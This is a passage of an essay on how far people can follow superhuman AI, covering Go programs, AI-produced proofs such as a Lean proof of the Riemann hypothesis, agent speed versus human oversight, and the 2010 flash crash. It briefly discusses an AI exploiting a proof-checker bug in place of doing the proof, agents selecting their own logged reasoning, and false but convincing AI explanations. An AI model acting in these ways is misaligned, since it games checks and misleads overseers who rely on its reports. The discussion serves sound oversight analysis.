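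Games also have a clear measure of success. Shin and colleagues could grade millions of decisions because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and KataGo can estimate the chance of winning. If an AI recommended a strange tax policy, economists might wait ten years for the results and then disagree about whether they were good.

The third advantage is that players can replay a game as often as they like. Someone who doubts the explanation of move 37 can put the stone elsewhere and have a program play out the rest of the game thousands of times. The study of Go decisions used 58 billion simulated patterns of play. A government that followed an AI's advice in a crisis could not go back and try the alternative.

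Chess may also limit how far a program can get ahead of us, if the best players are only several hundred Elo points short of perfect play. Nobody knows of a similar limit in science or politics. For these reasons, people would probably find it harder to follow a superintelligence in other fields than grandmasters find it to follow chess programs.

AlphaZero couldn't talk, so Schut and colleagues had to teach with only examples and calculated moves. An AI that uses language might be easier to learn from, because it could give its reasons, answer questions and adapt the lesson to the pupil. This would help a great deal if the reasons were true, but a pupil who couldn't check them might find a false explanation just as convincing.

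It is less clear whether a superintelligence would make similar blunders. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to make an AI robust, because the rules give an attacker few options and the programs already play far better than people. Since robustness is hard to achieve even in Go, they expect it to be harder in open-ended settings. But the programs they attacked were fixed during play, so they could lose to the same trick repeatedly. A superintelligence that learned from experience might lose to it only once, since even KataGo needed relatively little extra training to resist an attack it had already seen. Outside a game, though, a single loss could do serious harm.

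## AI mathematics and cryptography: checked, explained or neither

Players have had years to study superhuman chess and Go programs. In 2026, AI systems produced so much new mathematics that experts often had only days or weeks to study a result, and the most famous new proof ran to millions of lines. Mathematics is useful for studying opacity because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even when nobody knows why the theorem is true.

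### Results that experts could follow

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives a number that grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an AI disproved the conjecture, which had been open for 80 years (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*), by showing that for some fixed ε, arbitrarily large arrangements exceed this limit. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, judged the disproof fit for publication, and a referee can make that judgement only about an argument that people can follow.

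A US standard adopted in 2000 specifies certain elliptic curves for protecting data, and anyone can recompute each curve from a published number called its seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. This worried people because an agency that knew of a weakness affecting one curve in a billion could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. An NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people went looking for it.

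In October 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had found the real origin of the seeds in under half an hour. Someone had generated them with an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness much less likely. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. If the clock counted seconds, a decade would give only about 315 million starting points, compared with about 10^48 possible seeds, so a wrong explanation this short would almost certainly fail to produce even one of the actual seeds.

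HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, found an attack on it in 60 hours. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The attack effectively halves a key's strength in bits. A drop from 128 bits to 64 makes a key about eighteen billion billion times easier to break. The designers probably understood the attack, since they withdrew HAWK so quickly.

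All three discoveries were surprising in the mild sense. Other results have taken longer to understand. Mathematicians had wondered since 1947 whether the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a smooth and consistent way to label its points with triplets of complex numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in August 2026 that it does. Alpöge had written the paper with Claude, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found it too badly written to check quickly, Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a news column on AI and mathematics. Another mathematician, Phillip Engel, wrote a clearer version and did enough of the computations to convince himself. A researcher at OpenAI then proved a version of the statement in a form that a computer could check. Abouzaid said this made people confident of the result, but that the effort to understand Alpöge's argument had only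 just begun.

### Seventeen million lines

Three months later, Alpöge released a much harder case. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, extended to complex values of *s*. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. If so, the number of primes below *x* never differs from a simple estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. The estimate is about 1,700 too high, and the square root of a billion is about 31,600.

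Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it with Claude, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The whole proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code so that software can check each step. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who ran his own check, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the release contained 175,187 files with about 17 million lines in total.

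Claude could also write the argument in English, but that didn't help much. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) quotes Alpöge calling the English version a "massive, unreadable travesty". Reading the Lean code, at one line every five seconds for eight hours a day, would take one person about eight years. Fifty mathematicians could divide the code and finish in two months, but each would have read only a fiftieth of it.

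McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it last of three new results by how well people had digested them. All three came from Alpöge's work with AI, two of them with human co-authors. The best digested, about an idealised fluid without friction, had a proof that people could read. The next, about a fluid with friction, had a clear strategy but needed a proper write-up.

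### What a Lean check establishes

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof leaves for an expert to fill in. In Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Mathematicians can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

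A claim that a proof is "checked in Lean" can still mean less than it appears to. Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the Riemann proof, lists four questions to ask about any such claim. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November, one day after the proof, answered yes to all four.

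| Question | What can go wrong | What people did for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary mathematics? | A slip turns it into a different theorem | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Parts are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The code changes a definition along the way | Compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement, using two independent tools |
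| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the kernel lets a false step through | Ran the proof through several independent checkers |

A person always has to answer the first question. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* is never equal to *c*^*n*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, although its kernel would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a hard theorem easy is more dangerous, because there would then be a valid proof of the wrong statement.

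There is very little to read for the Riemann proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the lines that state the theorems and removes each clause to see what it was for. Without the clause that excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement is false. Another clause excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition gives one there, which happens to be about −0.977. If it had been 0, the statement without that clause would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

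The fourth question became more pressing in 2026, because AI had become very good at finding bugs, including bugs in Lean's kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the fear that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof it was asked for, although Breitner had never seen one try without being told to. Under his supervision, Claude wrote a new checker and proved that it could not accept a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that this guarantee is limited, because the official kernel checked the proof about the new checker, the proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the software that runs the checker could have bugs of its own. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into a second programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur. The Riemann proof passed both versions, Lean's own kernel,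 and checkers that other people had written independently.

So the Riemann hypothesis is true, and people know that as securely as they know anything in mathematics. But the check doesn't explain why it is true, and it doesn't cover any English text that comes with the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They show that the result's Lean proof and written proof don't correspond, so someone who studied the written proof would learn a different argument from the one the computer checked.

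### Alien, or only long?

Readers may fail to understand a proof because it is too long or because its ideas are too strange. More time and more people can overcome length, but they might not help with ideas that no human can form.

The 17 million lines are poor evidence of strangeness. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, but human mathematicians proved that theorem in the 1990s and have taught the proof ever since. The human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, also fills well over 10,000 journal pages.

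It is also possible to outline the Riemann proof. Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well:

1. Number theory sets a ceiling. Certain weighted sums over the primes up to *x* stay below *x*^(½+9ε), where ε can be as small as you like, throughout stretches of the number line that begin as far out as you like.
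2. A zero with a real part above ½ would eventually push those sums through the ceiling, so there is no such zero.
3. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across ½. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left, and they must all lie on the line.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, and Alpöge has described the idea behind it. The idea comes from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem about polynomials. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeated ones. If you can build one with a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *N* is at most *D*/*m*, so a larger *m* gives a tighter limit. You test for repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

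*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on how Claude got round this. Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", a known technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. It proposed using about √*X* lifts for a sum of length *X*, so a sum of length one million needs about a thousand. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" At least for him, the strangest step was surprising in the same way as AlphaGo's move 37, and he could see the point of it once he saw the step itself.

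The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how unusual the proof is. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs, two from AI and three from people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to an even division among 12 fields. It also had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%. Zador adds that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in it. He compares the approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search, except that it searches across many fields as well as deep into one.

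This is rough evidence, as Zador warns. He isn't a mathematician, and a program sorted the steps into fields by the names of files and results. Alpöge's release also had to include any background that Mathlib lacked, which could make any proof of a deep theorem look broad. But experts have the same impression. Tao's first look suggested that the proof uses the full power of two highly developed areas of number theory. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. If Tao and Nuccio are right, human specialists already understand most of the ingredients, though perhaps no one person understands them all.

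An AI's proofs can also differ from ours without being hard to follow. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the results each proof cites. The AI proofs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones, even when different models wrote them. They were more likely to diverge from human proofs on the more complex propositions. But this is school geometry, so anyone who can follow Euclid could presumably follow the AI proofs too.

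The Riemann proof therefore looks long and dense rather than alien. But nobody has yet read all of the hard estimate, and it could contain an idea that nobody can explain.

### The first attempts to digest it

Alpöge expected people to simplify the proof enormously before long, and they began within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its readable edition is less than a fiftieth of the original length. A compact edition, not meant for people to read, is a quarter as long as the readable one. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed all six checkers he ran on it.

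McBurnett lists several other efforts from the same ten days, most of which also relied on AI.

| Version | Length | How far it explains the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean release | About 17 million lines | Nobody has read it through |
| Sernau's readable edition | About 300,000 lines | Still code, but with a reading guide |
| Rubinstein's draft | 265 pages | Reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, without proving any of them |
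| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | States which steps it takes on trust |

The Riemann proof lost 98% of its lines in five days, so most of its original length was unnecessary. Some chess endgames, by contrast, may have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself. Among the shorter documents on the proof, Rubinstein's draft is short partly because it leaves the hardest part for later, as it states. Its central inequality is the same kind of hard estimate that Naskręcki's outline begins with. People are keen to learn the proof. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths, 2026) describes a Cambridge lecture theatre packed with hundreds of mathematicians when Thorne, a number theorist, spoke about it on 1 December.

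*An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (March 2026) predicted that explaining formal proofs automatically would be much harder than producing them. An explanation has to suit its audience and requires a deep grasp of the surrounding mathematics. So far the prediction has held up. AI turned the whole Riemann argument into checked code, but the explanations it helped people write are incomplete. They are also less reliable than the code, because no kernel checks English prose, so even a convincing explanation may not describe the proof that passed.

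### Does a proof have to give understanding?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that a formal proof alone leaves a problem unsolved. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), written about the Navier–Stokes result before the Riemann proof appeared, distinguishes a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and De Toffoli and Duede say it has given mathematicians an answer but not a solution. They compare it to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

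They also argue that you can, at least in principle, check a traditional proof yourself, whereas with 17 million lines of Lean you have to trust software. But very few people have ever checked a proof as long as the classification of finite simple groups, and everyone else takes their word for it. Anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the Lean check, and dozens of people did so within a day.

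Hales comes closest to treating verification as enough. He values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". He has good reason to, because his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was so hard to check that he began a project to formalise it. That project took about 20 years of human labour. A proof that people can read may also be wrong. An influential 1996 paper asserted that the six-dimensional sphere had no complex structure, but mathematicians now think the paper is mistaken.

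A starker example appeared on the same day as Alpöge's proof, which mathematicians could rely on but couldn't read. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians could read this one, but they couldn't rely on it. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

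De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians need both kinds of proof, so the dispute is mainly about the value of a formal proof on its own. "Empty triumph", the phrase in the title of their later article, understates that value. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them became unconditional on the day the proof passed, and none of them depends on knowing why the hypothesis holds.

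Understanding matters more when people want to build on the method, though AI may be able to do part of that work too. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to whole families of related number systems, assuming three published theorems. If that continues, a line of mathematics could keep growing while people understand only its results, and De Toffoli and Duede would have a stronger case that something had gone wrong.

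### More proofs than anyone can digest

A single unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be manageable, because hundreds of people would want to understand it. Most theorems attract far less attention. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting the community to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first two the most. Tao predicts "proof indigestion", in which correct proofs pile up faster than people can explain them, referee them or fit them into textbooks.

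He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, because it is where a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". An extreme example is the theorem that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument for it in 1799, but the argument had a gap and mathematicians mostly ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the theorem in six pages.

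Better writing by AI would help, but Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. People slow down when they write about the parts they found difficult, perhaps adding an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to concentrate. An AI may write the routine steps and the crucial one equally smoothly, or dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the new idea. But AI explanations are not always bad. Tao cites an independent test from earlier in 2026, in which experts graded AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. Seven problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions.

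Soon after Tao's essay, in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, more than mathematicians could quickly absorb. If each paper needed two referees for a week, the reviewing would take one person almost 28 years. Torres notes that most of the results came from a single prompt. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI gave poor credit for earlier ideas and split 372 results over 719 documents. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field an explanation of what they did, including which steps are new, but OpenAI left readers to work that out.

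Mathematicians have long rewarded whoever proves a theorem first, and Lean now lets people claim a theorem before they can explain it. According to a September post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers were already using Lean to time-stamp their claims. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving good explanations the kind of academic credit that has historically gone to new proofs. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support putting the whole subject into formal code but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

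Many of the October results are neither checked nor explained. More than half of the papers came without Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of those because of a sign error. About 290 theorems did come with code, but in about 38 of these cases, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One such paper is about Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its code covers one of the paper's corollaries, so a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily believe that a computer had checked all of it.

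## Actions too fast to follow

A trainee might be able to explain any one step taken by an agent that trades shares or rewrites software. But if the agent takes thousands of steps in the time a person needs to read one, nearly all of them will take effect before anyone has explained them. Its overseers can't put the steps aside to study later, as mathematicians can with an unread proof, because the steps have effects in the meantime.

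### Ten thousand times faster

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that an AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person on hardware that already exists. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to their book, gives the basis for the figure:

1. A transistor, the basic switch in a computer chip, can switch on and off billions of times a second.
2. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so a transistor can switch at least ten million times for each spike.
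3. Suppose the work of one spike takes a thousand switches, one after another. The machine is then still 10,000 times faster.

The calculation allows any number of transistors to work at the same time, and counts only the steps that must happen one after another. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a thousand such steps a generous allowance, though they acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires. They present the figure as a lower bound on what is physically possible, so it doesn't predict how fast any particular AI will run.

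A forum post titled *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* makes the usual objection. To produce each token, or fragment of a word, a large language model may have to use billions of stored numbers called weights, and one chip can't process them all at once. A commenter on the post estimates that Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 564,000 multiplications at a time, so a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 ticks of the chip's clock for each token. At 1.755 billion ticks a second, that allows at most about 5,700 tokens a second. In practice, chips are slower still, because they spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

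The commenter adds that a machine with a separate multiplier for every weight could run perhaps one or two million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. The objection is therefore mainly about cost. Anyone with that much silicon could run one extremely fast thinker or many slower ones, and might well prefer the slower ones. The 10,000-fold estimate is more convincing as a claim about what engineers could build than as a forecast of how the first superintelligence will run.

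An agent thinking at 10,000 times human speed would do about a week of thinking in a minute, 14 months in an hour, and 27 years in a day. An overseer who slept for eight hours would wake up nine years behind. If the agent thought in words, at 10,000 times the rate at which people read, keeping up would take 30,000 people reading in eight-hour shifts, and each would see only a tiny part of its reasoning.

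### The slowest step sets the limit

Thinking is only part of most tasks. Suppose that a fraction *s* of a task must run at the world's pace, and that the agent does the rest *k* times faster than a person. The whole task then goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

This can't exceed 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a task that would take a person a year of round-the-clock work and waiting, with *k* at 10,000.

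| Share of the task at the world's pace | Speed-up | Time the task takes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 months |
| 10% | 10 | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 99 | 4 days |
| 0.1% | 909 | 10 hours |
| None | 10,000 | 53 minutes |

Software has a small *s*, because the agent waits only for its programs to compile and its tests to run. So does electronic trading, where an exchange can fill an order in well under a thousandth of a second. Persuasion is a less obvious case, because each conversation runs at the listener's pace. But a machine can hold a million conversations at once, so a campaign to reach a million voters might take half an hour.

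Clinical trials have a large *s*. To find out whether a drug prevents relapses for a year, doctors have to wait a year. Construction does too, since builders commonly wait 28 days to test concrete's strength. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. It predicts the greatest acceleration in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less in particle physics and drug development.

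An agent can sometimes reduce *s* by running experiments in parallel or simulating them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's companion, predicts that physical tests would not hinder a superintelligence much, which implies that *s* would be small even in engineering.

A large *s* also gives overseers time to read. In the 10% case, the agent spends about 36 days waiting and only 47 minutes thinking. In those 47 minutes it produces nearly 7,900 hours of thought, which 27 people working eight-hour days could read during the wait. A team of 27 is far more manageable than one of 30,000, but their reading helps only if the wait comes before the step that does the harm. The wait does come first in a drug trial, but a trading program can lose the money before the wait begins.

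Human approval is also slow, so an owner in a hurry has a reason to drop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the pressure with a scenario in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

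### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

Simple programs have already acted too fast for people to follow. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main account is a joint report by the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

According to that report, markets were already nervous when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to send orders equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Posner,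 in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, cites a newspaper's estimate that a sale of this size would normally take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. According to the report, as described in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Soon they were trading mostly with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program was set to sold faster as volume rose, so it sped up even though the market was falling. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts.

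An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. The prices of many individual shares were still erratic. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that some shares traded at a penny or less and others at $100,000.

None of these programs was clever. A human dealer with the same instructions would probably have called the client when the price started to collapse.

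Regulators took 147 days to explain the crash, about 16,000 times as long as the 13 minutes of selling they described. Five days after the crash, Chilton (2010), in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*, insisted that "We don't know" was not an acceptable answer from regulators. The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and the full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

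The 2010 report didn't settle what caused the crash. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), press reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an investment company that had said in May it was only one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day. Long-term investors on the selling side sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts during those 13 minutes, so the program accounted for less than half of their selling. Those on the buying side bought only about 50,000. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders. The report hadn't mentioned him, and people still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

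The collapse would have been confusing even if it had happened slowly, because it came from the way the programs interacted and the records were scattered among many firms and exchanges. But if it had been slower, somebody could have stopped the sale while they worked out what was happening.

### Years of work in days

The trading programs were fast because their rules were simple. By 2026, AI agents were also doing difficult intellectual work too fast for people to follow. Kevin Buzzard had £1 million and five years to put much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised the entire proof in 11 days, and Buzzard confirmed in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it checks out.

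Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement during the run, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Even the agents underestimated their pace. According to the paper's timeline, their shared plan on the fifth morning allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a theorem of Barry Mazur's, a major ingredient of the proof. They finished at about 9:40 that evening.

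The classification of finite simple groups was a larger job, with an original proof of about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of agents that formalised all of it in 24 days, or about 625 pages a day, producing 43.1 million lines of code. A Chinese news article, 韩's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026), reports that 15 people had needed six years to formalise just one part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, and that an AI system built by a team at Tsinghua University had formalised that theorem and three others in about seven months. In early September, a member of that team thought the full classification was still very far off, but Axiom released its formalisation on 26 October.

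A team of agents can produce text faster than people can read it, even if no single agent thinks especially fast. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the August run produced about 6 billion tokens. In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens, though they started with a list of milestones and 47 results from the first run. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations used about 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. The table's last column compares each team's output with one person reading 250 words a minute without a break, counting a token as three-quarters of a word.

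| Project | Agents | Time | Output compared with one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August 2026 | Dozens | 11 days | 1,100 times faster |
| Fermat again, with a head start | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 3,500 times faster |
| Navier–Stokes, including formalisation | About 10,000 | 105 hours | 62,000 times faster |

These figures are rough, and much of the text must have been duplicated effort or dead ends that nobody needs to read. Still, by this measure the largest team has already passed 10,000 times human speed.

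The Fermat proof was produced quickly, but it wasn't mysterious. Buzzard says it faithfully follows the early literature and that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about the theorem from it. They had no such literature to guide them through the Riemann proof, which nobody had read.

### What a record can recover

When speed is the only problem, a good record lets people catch up later. Cursor's *self driving codebases* describes an experiment with teams of coding agents. The company logged every message, action and output with a timestamp so that staff could replay what had happened. The logs were so large that staff also used AI to search them for patterns.

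Anthropic's timeline of the Fermat run is precise enough to show three agents noticing the same finished result within 25 seconds of each other. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts of its own reasoning, and Anthropic hasn't independently verified the mathematics in them. This matters little when a separate program has checked the proof. It would be a poor way to investigate an agent that might have something to hide, because the agent would be choosing the evidence.

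A record is more useful if it shows people which parts are doubtful. Axiom's formalisation exposed 34 noteworthy points where the code had to depart from the published proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, provides a public map of the proof and a section for errata. An expert can start with those 34 points and let the computer check most of the 43.1 million lines.

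Even a detailed record can omit what investigators most want to know. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) notes that, for the flash crash, regulators had data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes at each exchange for every millisecond of the day. But prices and orders don't show why a trader withdrew from the market. Investigators also couldn't rerun the afternoon without the large sale to see whether prices would still have collapsed.

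An explanation also doesn't reverse the damage. Exchanges keep the official record of who bought what, so they were able to cancel more than 20,000 of the flash-crash trades. But they cancelled only trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash, so someone who had sold at half price still bore the loss. Kiplinger describes the effect on ordinary investors' confidence as long-lasting. If a company's AI agent deletes a database, the company might restore it from a backup, but if the agent publishes customers' medical records, a log of its actions won't make them private again. In the 1,000-agent Fermat experiment, Anthropic kept the agents off the internet and had an automatic classifier check every command before it ran.

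## How much command of the physical world intelligence can give

The programs behind the flash crash could only buy and sell, but in the popular picture a superintelligence would also build things that people would take for magic. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop "truly sci-fi technologies" within a year or two of starting work. Her examples are spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, and molecular nanotechnology, which means machines built by placing each atom precisely.

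*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes this forecast and divides it into two claims. The first is that once AI does all AI research, AIs will soon be far better than human experts. The second is that enough of these AIs could build the technologies in a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first claim quite plausible but complains that almost nobody has studied the second, which depends on how hard the technologies are to build as well as on how clever the builders are.

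### Factories that already exist

Yudkowsky and Soares start their case in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* with living things. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy itself in less than a day. Like every living cell, it contains ribosomes, tiny assemblers that read genetic instructions and join amino acids into whatever protein the instructions specify. Some proteins help make non-protein materials, such as the mineral in bone.

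Algae prove that microscopic machines can build more of themselves from sunlight, air, water and a few minerals. They also show that a shortage of light or nutrients can limit such machines' growth. A cell weighing a trillionth of a gram that doubled every day would become more than a tonne of cells in 60 days, but algae in a pond run short of light or nutrients first.

The physicist Richard Feynman reasoned from biology in a similar way in a 1959 lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. He estimated that all the books ever written contained about 10^15 bits of information. At 100 atoms per bit, storing them would take 10^17 atoms, enough for a cube about 460,000 atoms wide. Atoms in a solid are roughly a quarter of a nanometre apart, so the cube would be about an eighth of a millimetre across, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. Feynman knew that 100 atoms per bit was a safe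 estimate because DNA uses only about 50.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lecture remarkably prescient, and point out that a two-terabyte memory card now holds about a fifty-seventh of Feynman's total. But the card is tens of thousands of times bigger than his speck, so after almost 67 years engineers are still more than a million times short of the density he described. Feynman was right about what physics allows, but nobody could tell from that how long engineers would take to achieve it.

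### Why evolution stops short

Living things are also far from the physical limits. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times, and perhaps hundreds of times, weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* attributes this to how proteins evolve. A random mutation can slightly change a loosely held molecule and occasionally improve it, whereas a change to a tightly bonded one is less likely to produce anything useful.

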